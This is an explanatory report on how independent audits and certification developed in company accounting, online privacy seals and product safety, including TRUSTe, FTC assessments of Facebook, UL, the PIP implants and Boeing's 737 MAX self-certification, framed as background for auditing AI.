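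American auditors narrowed their promises further in the early 1930s. The firm Touche, Niven had approved the accounts of a fraudulent company, and in *Ultramares v. Touche* a court held that outsiders who lost money could sue an auditor for gross negligence as well as fraud. Leading auditors responded by moving away from certifying a company's financial position and toward giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles, which was easier to defend in court.

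Bourveau and colleagues found this change in the auditors' statements, which became about 50 per cent longer and much more alike. Much of the change began before the SEC existed, and it also affected companies outside the mandate. The accountants' institute and the New York Stock Exchange had been working on common practices since the 1920s. In the United States, private bodies therefore started to develop standards while most audits were still voluntary, which is consistent with the four-step sequence. But they did so partly because they feared lawsuits, and the standards made the auditor's promise more precise partly by having the auditor promise less.

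The new SEC had the power to set auditing rules but at first left them to the profession. Congress then did not examine the system thoroughly for more than 40 years, according to a Senate subcommittee quoted in Wiesen (1978), a study of how Congress treated auditors in 1933 and 1934.

A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, exposed in 1938, led the SEC to take more interest in auditing. The company had reported inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had neither inspected the inventory nor contacted the customers, because normal practice did not require them to. The accountants' own institute made both checks standard only in 1939, after the fraud was exposed and while the SEC was still investigating. The SEC Historical Society dates the commission's report to December 1940.

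Some American companies also set up audit committees, groups of directors who oversee the auditor's work. Maltby and Chandler cite research by Paul Collier suggesting that companies did this more to avoid new legislation than because the committees were effective.

The profession continued to supervise itself until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed as well. The demand view is right that a discredited auditor can lose its business, but a criminal prosecution contributed to Andersen's collapse, which came too late to protect Enron's investors.

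In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with power to inspect audit firms, set auditing standards and punish violations. Neither investors' demand nor the profession's own rules had produced an outside inspector with these powers. Some researchers now propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB.

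### What a voluntary audit tells a lender

One drawback of compulsory audits is that a careful company can no longer stand out by choosing to be audited. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), tested this idea using Britain's 2004 decision to exempt many more small private companies from compulsory audits.

The researchers studied 5,139 companies that had been required to have an audit in 2003. In the first year that audits were optional, 3,440 (67 per cent) kept the audit and 1,699 (33 per cent) dropped it. Companies that kept it received better credit ratings than the year before, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. Lennox describes these results in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore.

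These companies were audited in both years, so lenders had no more checking to rely on in 2004 than in 2003, but the companies had now chosen to be audited. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the rating agencies saw the choice itself as a favourable sign. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit, but this result is harder to interpret because dropping it both removed the outside check and sent a bad signal.

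In the last year that audits were compulsory, companies that later dropped the audit paid an average of £4,270, compared with £5,680 for those that kept it. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for company size and choice of audit firm, which suggests that the two groups already differed. Some companies had apparently been buying the cheapest audit that would satisfy the law, so requiring audits may not make every company want a thorough one.

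The study supports the demand view, since two-thirds of the companies kept paying for audits they could have stopped buying. But it does not show that a market could have created a trustworthy audit from nothing. By 2004 British law had long required auditors to be qualified, and written professional standards had existed for decades. Rating agencies knew roughly what an audit meant before companies were free to refuse one. In a new field such as AI, a buyer may not know whether a voluntary audit was serious or brief.

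Better ratings do not prove that the companies that kept the audit were safer borrowers. The signal also depends on some companies declining the audit, because lenders would have learned little from the choice if all 5,139 had kept it.

### How much of the history demand can explain

In Britain and the United States, many companies hired professional auditors although no general law required it, and private bodies in the United States also began to standardise audit work. Legislation was needed to make audits universal and to subject auditors to public inspection, and it usually followed a fraud or a crash. Scandals sometimes led to better standards without legislation, as with the stock checks of 1939 and the British standards committee of 1970.

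Historians disagree about why companies accepted audits voluntarily. Some think they did so mainly to avoid something worse. This explanation fits the British railways well, since their directors offered elected auditors while fighting a government audit. It fits American companies in the 1920s less well, because most of those on the New York exchange had auditors several years before the crash led Congress to regulate them.

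Businesses may also have preferred audits to publicity. In a study reported by Maltby and Chandler, witnesses to British company-law inquiries between the 1830s and 1890s generally favoured compulsory audits over compulsory publication of accounts, because competitors could read published accounts. A private audit let a company offer its shareholders some reassurance without revealing much to competitors.

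The most serious objection is that auditors have their own interests. As the accounting scholar Peter Armstrong put it, "Monitors are agents too". If investors need an auditor because they cannot trust the manager, they also need a reason to trust the auditor, whom the manager usually selects. Reputation may provide one, but an auditor can sometimes do poor work and keep a good reputation because outsiders rarely see the work. If another monitor is hired to watch the auditor, investors need a reason to trust that monitor too.

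Maltby and Chandler add that Watts and Zimmerman treat medieval guilds and Victorian railways as if their members and managers had wanted the same things from an audit. The Oldham shareholders wanted to control their mills, while many railway directors wanted help catching dishonest staff. Both would count as voluntary buyers in a table of audit rates, although only the shareholders used audits to check the people in charge.

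## How privacy seals, self-certification and ordered assessments fared

Voluntary checks face a harder test in online privacy than in company accounting. Shareholders eventually find out if their company has run out of money, but people who type their address into a website may never learn who else received it. Customers of AI developers have a similar problem, because they must judge a company's claims without seeing what the company does internally.

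In the late 1990s, American websites began displaying privacy seals, logos telling visitors that an outside organisation vouched for the site. The two best-known came from TRUSTe, founded in 1996, and BBBOnline, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of associations that handle complaints about businesses. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Edelman (2009) notes in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to the rules the FTC was threatening.

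### Why a seal can attract the worst websites

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Suppose there are 900 honest websites and 100 dishonest ones. Well-known honest sites gain little from a seal, so only 90 honest sites buy one. Dishonest sites gain more, because visitors might otherwise stay away, so 20 of them buy one. If the organisation selling the seal does not check closely enough to turn them down, 20 of the 110 sites with seals (18 per cent) are dishonest, compared with 80 of the 890 without (9 per cent). Because of this effect, which economists call adverse selection, visitors would do better to avoid sites with the seal.

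Edelman looked for this pattern using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. The difference was smaller, but still statistically significant, among sites that had sign-up forms or downloads.

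Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also did not test what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules mainly covered what a site disclosed about its use of personal information and did not restrict spyware or the volume of email, so a site could deserve its seal yet fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct would still have been misled.

TRUSTe replied to Edelman that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four sites he had criticised by name was on its membership list by mistake and had never had a seal. Such errors could not easily explain the result, since more than half of the 50 failing sites would have to have been listed by mistake for TRUSTe's failure rate to match that of other sites.

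The seal also seems to have got worse as its membership grew. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the later tests, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that they had not changed, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison. It suggests that a poor seal can survive because visitors who learned to trust it when its members were respectable companies may take years to notice that the membership has changed.

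TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because it earned a fee for every site it certified and nothing for turning one away. It withdrew only two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million people's details despite promising not to.

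BBBOnline checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local BBB chapter. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample failed, about 1 per cent. That is too few sites to show that the stricter seal worked. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnline's members did slightly worse than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. The extra checking slowed applications, and BBBOnline issued only 631 privacy certificates before it stopped taking new members and closed, while its laxer competitor kept operating.

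In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every member each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let members go on describing it as a non-profit organisation after it became a commercial company in 2008. It paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed check. In a statement quoted in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe said that the missed checks were under 10 per cent of those due and involved clients with contracts lasting several years.

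That defence is partly reasonable, since most members apparently did get their annual check. But visitors couldn't tell which seals were out of date. The FTC's case also concerned only whether the checks took place, and Edelman's results suggest that many of them would not have caught much.

### Better results among large websites

The accounting researchers Jamal, Maier and Sunder reached a much more favourable view of the American market in *Enforced Standards Versus Evolution by General Acceptance* (2003), which compared 100 busy American websites with 56 British ones. British sites were subject to a privacy law and a regulator, while most American sites had no legal duty even to publish a privacy policy.

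The researchers registered at each site under two invented identities, one that agreed to receive marketing and one that refused. Each identity had its own email address, so they could trace any message to the site that had received the address. They counted messages for 26 weeks. They also used software to record which sites placed cookies, small files that track visitors, and compared the results with the sites' published policies.

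| Measure | US sites | UK sites |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a privacy seal | 34% | None |
| Had a privacy policy the researchers could find | 97% | 77% |
| Let other companies place cookies | 79% | 50% |
| Disclosed those cookies, if they allowed them | 76% | 96% |
| Weekly emails after refusing marketing | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Weekly emails after accepting marketing | 8.44 | 9.20 |

The differences in email were not statistically significant, and in both countries a few sites sent most of the unwanted messages. Jamal and colleagues concluded that regulation had not improved privacy and had prevented a market for seals from developing. Their summary in the magazine Regulation (2003) added that none of the American sites that leaked customers' data had a seal. It also described a "race to the top", in which TRUSTe and BBBOnline had stricter disclosure standards than their rivals and far more customers.

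This is good evidence that large websites can behave decently without a privacy law. It also shows that a law does little if companies ignore it. British law required sites to let customers refuse marketing, but only 25 of the 56 gave the researchers a way to do so.

The evidence about seals is weaker. Edelman's figures imply that about 2 per cent of TRUSTe's members in 2001 were untrustworthy. A random sample of 34 members would contain fewer than one untrustworthy site on average, so the researchers could easily have found none even if adverse selection was already happening. They also chose busy sites, which had reputations to protect. Edelman's much larger sample included the obscure sites where visitors most needed a reliable seal.

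The email test could not detect a site that used people's data in other ways, such as building profiles for advertisers. The British sites did better on tracking by other companies, both in how many allowed it and in how many disclosed it. The American market did face some government pressure. When the researchers tested the American sites in 2001, the FTC had published studies of websites' privacy practices in each of the previous three years, and it could act against companies that deceived customers.

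### Self-certification for data from Europe

European privacy law also affected American companies, because a 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive European data if it told the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed seven privacy principles. The department then put the company on a public list.

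Safe Harbor self-certification was first-party assurance with a legal penalty for false statements. The Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU SAFE HARBOR LIST* called each company's statement an "enforceable representation", meaning the authorities could act if it was false, but no outsider had to check it before the company joined.

*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), a study for the Australian consultancy Galexia, examined all 1,597 entries on the October 2008 Safe Harbor list. Connolly removed duplicates, companies that handled no European data and lapsed members, which left 1,109 current members. Many of these had no accessible privacy policy, had a policy that did not mention Safe Harbor, or did not tell customers where to take a dispute. Only 348 met the basic requirements, even though Connolly tested compliance with just one of the seven principles.

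Some of Connolly's criteria were demanding. One excluded 107 companies that sent disputes to either of two expensive arbitrators. At least $1,430 was the charge for a case at one of these arbitrators, although the company might share the cost. Another criterion excluded 151 companies whose policies people could read only with a password or by contacting the company. Counting all of these companies as compliant would have brought the total to at most 606, little more than half of the current members.

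Another 206 organisations claimed to belong to Safe Harbor when they did not. Seal companies were supposed to help prevent this, but 36 of the 206 had a Safe Harbor seal from a third party, most often TRUSTe. Connolly found no sign that American authorities had acted against any of the false claims, some of which were several years old.

The European Commission had already received critical reviews in 2002 and 2004. The World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found no evidence that the department had ever audited the programme. Galexia (2013) later reported some improvement in compliance and enforcement, but said false claims remained common.

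A dispute about government surveillance ended Safe Harbor. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American intelligence gathering in 2013, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbor, mainly because the Commission had not shown that American law limited official access to the data or gave Europeans a remedy. The court accepted that self-certification could be lawful but said its reliability depended on effective ways to detect and punish violations.

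The replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and was struck down in 2020, again because of surveillance. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced it in 2023. Years of evidence that companies were making false statements led the Department of Commerce to do more checking under both replacements, but companies still certified themselves and could verify their own compliance without hiring an independent auditor.

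### Assessments ordered by the FTC

The FTC required outside checks of some companies it had accused of deceiving users. Its orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 made each company set up a privacy programme and have a third party assess it every two years. An FTC official predicted that an assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The official also said the agency did not want auditors who would approve everything.

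*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the published versions of the reports and found them much less thorough. Google's assessor considered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its staff in privacy and gave managers a form to complete when a problem arose. The 2012 report was 22 pages long and covered all of Google's products together.

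Google and Facebook chose attestation, one of several kinds of assurance work that the accounting profession allows. In an attestation, the company's managers state what their privacy programme does, and the assessor then looks for evidence that the statement is true. A programme that ignores a serious risk can therefore pass if the managers' statement doesn't mention that risk. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point by contrasting these assessments with audits against criteria someone else set in advance.

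Gray lists several things that the assessors appear to have left out:

- They did not trace where personal data went inside or outside the company.
- They did not examine whether users understood what they had agreed to.
- They checked the official privacy policy but not the other promises that executives made about privacy.
- They did not discuss known violations. Google's first report covered a period in which the FTC was investigating how the company tracked users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention the case.

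Gray could see only heavily redacted versions, so the full reports may have included some of this work. Gray had worked at the FTC and that year was working for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But anyone can check the criticism of the seven points against the published text.

Companies' freedom to choose their own criteria was a bigger problem than a shortage of criteria. The American accountants' institute already had detailed privacy principles, with examples of how to check them, but using them was optional, and Google and Facebook wrote their own checklists instead. This suggests that standards won't be enough to produce good audits if companies can ignore them.

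Facebook's assessments became controversial in 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Facebook had chosen the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. EPIC (2018) obtained the 2017 report, in which PwC said that Facebook's privacy controls were working "with sufficient effectiveness". The report covered the two years to February 2017. Facebook's executives had known about Cambridge Analytica since December 2015, but CBS News reported that it was unclear whether they had told PwC.

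According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC warned in its first report, in 2013, that Facebook had little evidence that it checked the phone makers that received its users' data. PwC still gave Facebook a favourable conclusion in that report and the next two.

A government audit of Facebook from the same period was more demanding. Ireland's data protection regulator reviewed the company in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes. The regulator could test Facebook against European privacy law, while PwC worked from the company's own account of its programme. This suggests that the criteria and authority behind an audit matter at least as much as the auditor's skill.

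A weak assessment may protect a company. When the FTC accused the identity-protection firm LifeLock of poor data security in 2015, one commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault security that a third-party assessor had approved. The FTC could also object to assessments it considered too narrow, as it did in 2017 with those submitted by Upromise, a savings-rewards company.

After Cambridge Analytica, the FTC changed the rules for Facebook through a $5 billion settlement, announced in 2019 and effective in 2020. The settlement required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves and, according to the FTC, not to rely primarily on statements by management. Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor, who must also meet the committee in private, according to an FTC fact sheet.

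In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had broken the order, and cited several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor, Protiviti, had identified. The public cannot judge how serious they were because the agency blacked out the details, as the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor pointed out. The FTC had changed the assessor's methods, powers and protection from dismissal all at once, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. Still, the contrast with PwC's three favourable reports gives some support to the view that better rules can improve private auditors.

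The dispute was still going on in late 2026. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement. Separately, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 43 million times in connection with Cambridge Analytica. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge, citing evidence of what Facebook knew internally, set the penalty at $25 billion in October. The lawsuit revealed much more about Facebook's conduct than the routine assessments of the time had.

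### Newer certificates, contracts and audit rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, offers certification designed to avoid the weaknesses of the old seals. Regulators approve the criteria, certifiers need accreditation, and a certificate lasts at most three years. Companies have made little use of it. Regulators did not approve the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022. A certificate leaves the company's legal duties unchanged, although regulators consider it when they set fines. A company therefore pays for an examination that might expose its faults and gets fairly limited protection in return.

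ISO/IEC 27701, a formal international standard published in 2019, sets requirements for how companies manage personal information. Companies can hire outside auditors to certify that they meet these requirements, but the certificate does not by itself count as certification under the GDPR.

The payment card industry has a much more widely used system. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Shops agree to follow the standard in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. The largest shops generally need a detailed assessment every year, often from an outside assessor approved by the industry's standards council. Smaller ones usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire. Card companies can fine the banks, which can pass the fines on to the shops, and a shop that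 refuses to comply may lose the ability to take cards.

The demand view explains this system well. Banks and card companies lose money when criminals steal card numbers, and they can require shops by contract to be audited and can cut off a shop's income. People whose personal data leaks from a website usually can't do either.

A shop can pass the assessment and still be insecure. The American retailer Target received a certificate of compliance in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. An annual assessment could not cover everything that happened in the months after it, and one failure does not show how many thefts the standard prevented. Such cases therefore do not prove some critics' claim that the assessments are only paperwork.

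Under California rules that took effect in January 2026, companies whose handling of personal information poses a significant security risk must have an annual cybersecurity audit. The largest must finish their first by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. As in the FTC's later order against Facebook, auditors may not rely primarily on management's statements. However, the rules are not an audit mandate in the strict sense, because a company can use its own internal auditors instead of an outsider if they are sufficiently independent of the staff who run its security. Companies confirm to the state that the audit took place but do not routinely send the report.

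### Whether privacy completed the sequence

Payment-card security came closest to moving from self-regulation to independent audit and formal standards. The card companies replaced their separate rules with a shared standard and outside assessors, and a Nevada law made the standard compulsory from 2010 for businesses in the state that accept cards. But contracts required large shops to be assessed from the start, so this is weak evidence that voluntary audits lead to standards. The standard also came from an industry body and protects only card data, a small part of privacy.

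Privacy as a whole did not follow the four steps. In Europe the law came first, and certification followed more than 20 years later. In the United States, voluntary seals did not develop into a trusted audit or produce a standard that the law adopted for websites in general. Children's privacy was a partial exception, since a 1998 law let the FTC approve private programmes for checking websites. TRUSTe ran one of these programmes, and its 2014 settlement required it to give the FTC more information about that work and keep records for ten years.

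Outside checks became stricter when somebody with power over the company insisted, as the card companies did with shops and the FTC did with Facebook after a scandal. Website visitors had no such power, and most could not tell which seals were awarded carefully. The FTC's endorsement in 1999 may have made matters worse by treating seals as a substitute for regulation. Ten years later, Edelman published evidence that the best-known seal was attracting untrustworthy sites.

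## How product testing and certification developed

Independent testing of physical products is much older than online privacy seals, and many of the standards it relies on have become law. Insurers paid for outside checks on steam boilers and electrical goods before any general law required them. For toys, written safety standards existed for decades before Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring American toymakers to use an outside laboratory.

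### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure inside it exceeds what its metal plates and joints can hold. Thousands exploded in the United States and Europe during the 19th century, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Congress began requiring inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 and strengthened the system in 1852, but boilers in American factories remained largely unregulated.

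Insurers took on some of the inspection work. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,000 people. The next year a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspections and insurance together. The company could refuse to insure a boiler that its inspectors thought dangerous. Unlike TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, a boiler insurer had to pay for its inspectors' mistakes.

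This gave the inspectors a good reason to be strict, but factories did not have to buy insurance, and explosions continued. In March 1905 a boiler blew up at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the building collapsed on the workers, and broken gas lines fed fires started by burning coals. The disaster killed 58 people. Massachusetts then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908.

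Other states and cities began to write their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. Manufacturers that sold across the country had good reason to want a single set of rules. ASME had established a code for testing boilers in 1884. It formed a new committee in 1911 and published a full 114-page boiler code in 1915. Much of the code was a design standard, with requirements for materials and construction, but a finished boiler also had to pass a performance test. Inspectors filled it with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak or crack instead of exploding.

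Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the ASME code into law. The code has also been the basis of an international accreditation programme since 1972, according to the magazine Invention & Technology.

The history of boiler inspection therefore gives the demand view some support, because insurers were inspecting boilers four decades before Massachusetts wrote its rules. But the national standard came after the first state rules and partly because of them, since conflicting state laws gave manufacturers more reason to agree on a common code.

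### Electrical goods

Electrical goods followed the four-step sequence more closely. In the 1890s, insurers covered buildings full of new, mostly untested electrical equipment. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where about 160,000 bulbs lit the grounds. The fair had no major electrical fire, according to *Our History* by UL Research Institutes, which grew out of Merrill's later work.

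Seventeen people died at the fair when a badly designed smokestack caught fire, according to *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a Scientific American article that UL sponsored. Merrill's inspections concerned electricity, so they offered no protection against the smokestack fire.

Insurers were impressed enough to help Merrill open a laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* names the backers as the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association. The laboratory had two employees and $350 of equipment, and Merrill ran its first test on 24 March 1894. In 1901 the laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories, now known as UL.

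Once UL had tested a switch or a lamp and found it safe, any insurer or city inspector could rely on the result without repeating the test. Manufacturers wanted approval because it made their goods easier for shops to sell and builders to install. Manufacturers also helped insurers pay for the early experiments, which gave UL some of the conflict of interest that privacy seals had. But the insurers who backed UL would have lost money if it had approved equipment that started fires.

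Common standards came soon after the first tests. In the mid-1890s Americans were using at least five competing sets of rules for electrical wiring. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies met in 1896 to reconcile them, and the insurers published the result as the National Electrical Code in 1897. UL began publishing its own standards in 1903. Cities and states gradually wrote the electrical code into their building rules, and local inspectors commonly accepted a UL mark as evidence that equipment was safe.

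Federal recognition of laboratories took much longer. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, named two approved testers in its rules, UL and Factory Mutual. A competing laboratory sued, and in 1988 OSHA opened approval to any private laboratory that could prove its competence and its independence from manufacturers and employers.

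*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes how the programme works. OSHA recognises a laboratory for five years at a time and only for particular standards, most of them written by private bodies such as UL. A new applicant had to pay more than $40,000 in fees. By 2012, OSHA had recognised 15 laboratories. Manufacturers may still sell uncertified equipment, but the law creates demand for certified goods by requiring employers to use certified versions of many products, including heaters, copiers and fire extinguishers.

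UL's mark now goes on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They add that voluntary incentives led many manufacturers to use outside testing, but that the rest often did so only when the law required it.

### Children's products

In June 2007 the American company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden toys from its Thomas & Friends range because their paint contained too much lead. That August Mattel, the largest American toymaker, began recalling its own toys for the same reason. Factories in China had made the toys for both companies. Lead can damage a child's brain, and parents cannot tell by looking whether paint contains it.

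Federal rules had limited lead in paint since 1978, and the industry had a detailed voluntary standard for toy safety, so a lack of standards was not the main problem. Mattel also had its own laboratories and a list of approved paint suppliers, but one of its contractors used paint from a supplier not on the list. The company's own checks did not catch this before the toys reached the shops.

Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It covers nearly all products for children aged 12 or younger and is enforced by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency. McAllister explains the steps:

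1. The CPSC decides which safety rules apply to a product. Some are its own, and others come from ASTM, a private standards body.
2. An accreditation body accredits a laboratory to test against those rules, using an international standard for laboratories.
3. The CPSC decides whether to accept that laboratory's accreditation.
4. The laboratory tests the product, and the manufacturer or importer issues a certificate based on the results.

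The company issues the certificate itself, based on evidence from a third party. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) makes clear that a product must comply with the rules whether or not it has a certificate. The company must also retest the product after any material change and at intervals while production continues.

Under the law Congress passed, a manufacturer can use a laboratory it owns if the laboratory protects its results from company pressure, lets staff report pressure confidentially and tells the CPSC at once about any attempt to interfere. In 2009 the CPSC accepted several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. This allowed Mattel to keep much of its testing in-house, though under stricter conditions than before.

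The law took several years to apply in full. Outside tests for lead paint became compulsory in December 2008, three months after the CPSC published its requirements for laboratories. The agency postponed enforcement of many other tests, including those for total lead content and for certain chemicals in plastics. In 2011 Congress exempted some products made by small manufacturers, defined as those making fewer than 7,500 units and earning less than $1 million. Nearly all the testing requirements applied by January 2012.

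This partly supports the business groups that say audits need standards and qualified auditors first. But Congress acted before all the tests were ready, starting with lead paint, which laboratories already knew how to measure, and adding other hazards later. Hundreds of laboratories in about 35 countries had joined the system by the time McAllister described it.

### Self-declaration and outside checks in Europe

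The European Union requires much less outside testing of ordinary products. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set broad safety requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. A manufacturer that follows one of these harmonised standards can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer tests the product, keeps the technical records, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. In most cases it can then sell the product without outside approval. Even a toymaker can usually rely on its own declaration if harmonised standards cover all the toy's hazards.

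Riskier products, such as heart pacemakers, must be assessed by a notified body. This is a private or public organisation that a national government has judged competent and reported, or "notified", to the European Commission. Depending on the law, it may review the design, test the product or inspect the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The EU's AI Act uses a version of this system.

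Brundage and colleagues see this as evidence that self-declaration and outside assessment can work together. A manufacturer that signs a declaration accepts legal responsibility for it. Authorities spot-check goods on sale and can order recalls or impose fines. Retailers and insurers also ask to see the paperwork.

Energy Star, an American label for efficient appliances, used to let manufacturers declare for themselves that their products qualified. In 2010 government investigators reported obtaining the label for several products that did not exist, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. McAllister records that the Environmental Protection Agency then required tests by a recognised laboratory and certification by an outside body, starting in 2011. Unlike the boiler and toy cases, this change did not need a disaster or a new act of Congress.

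### What PIP's notified body did not check

Outside certification can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by March 2010, when the French regulator took them off the market.

PIP had a certificate from a notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always announced its visits. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

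TÜV Rheinland's main task was to assess PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to keep every implant the same as the approved design. PIP could therefore show inspectors one set of materials and use another. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees had hidden evidence from TÜV Rheinland. The inspectors might have noticed that PIP was buying too little medical gel if they had compared its purchases with the number of implants it sold. Laboratory tests on finished implants could also have identified the wrong silicone.

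Instead, surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often, and the French regulator inspected the factory. Mas later went to prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. If it did what the rules required, the rules were partly at fault, because they let an inspector certify a manufacturer without testing its products.

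In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the amount of important raw materials a company bought with the amount of finished goods it made. A new medical devices law, which has applied since May 2021, made surprise visits compulsory but required only one every five years. It also brought in experts from the Commission and other countries to help national authorities assess notified bodies.

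Notified bodies had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and too few had the capacity to reassess the thousands of devices already in use. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules.

### How Boeing came to certify much of its own work

PIP deceived an outside inspector, whereas the American government delegated much of the inspection of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. This partly reversed the move from self-assessment to outside checks, although the aircraft still needed a government certificate.

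The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years the FAA has let some employees of manufacturers check compliance on its behalf, because they know the product well and the agency has limited staff. In 2005 it created a broader system that gave companies more tasks and, according to government auditors, significantly reduced its own role in approving the people who did them. At Boeing these people, called authorised representatives, worked for the company but were supposed to represent the FAA.

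The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep the most important decisions. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 authorised representatives.

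The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and many pilots did not know the software existed. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

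Some authorised representatives had raised important safety problems inside Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In Boeing's own survey from November 2016, which more than 520 people took, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", most of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

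The survey covered more than the 737 MAX, and people who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, told Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But a reporting procedure might not help an engineer whose career depended on the company. In a separate survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, published in draft in 2020, 54 per cent said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately.

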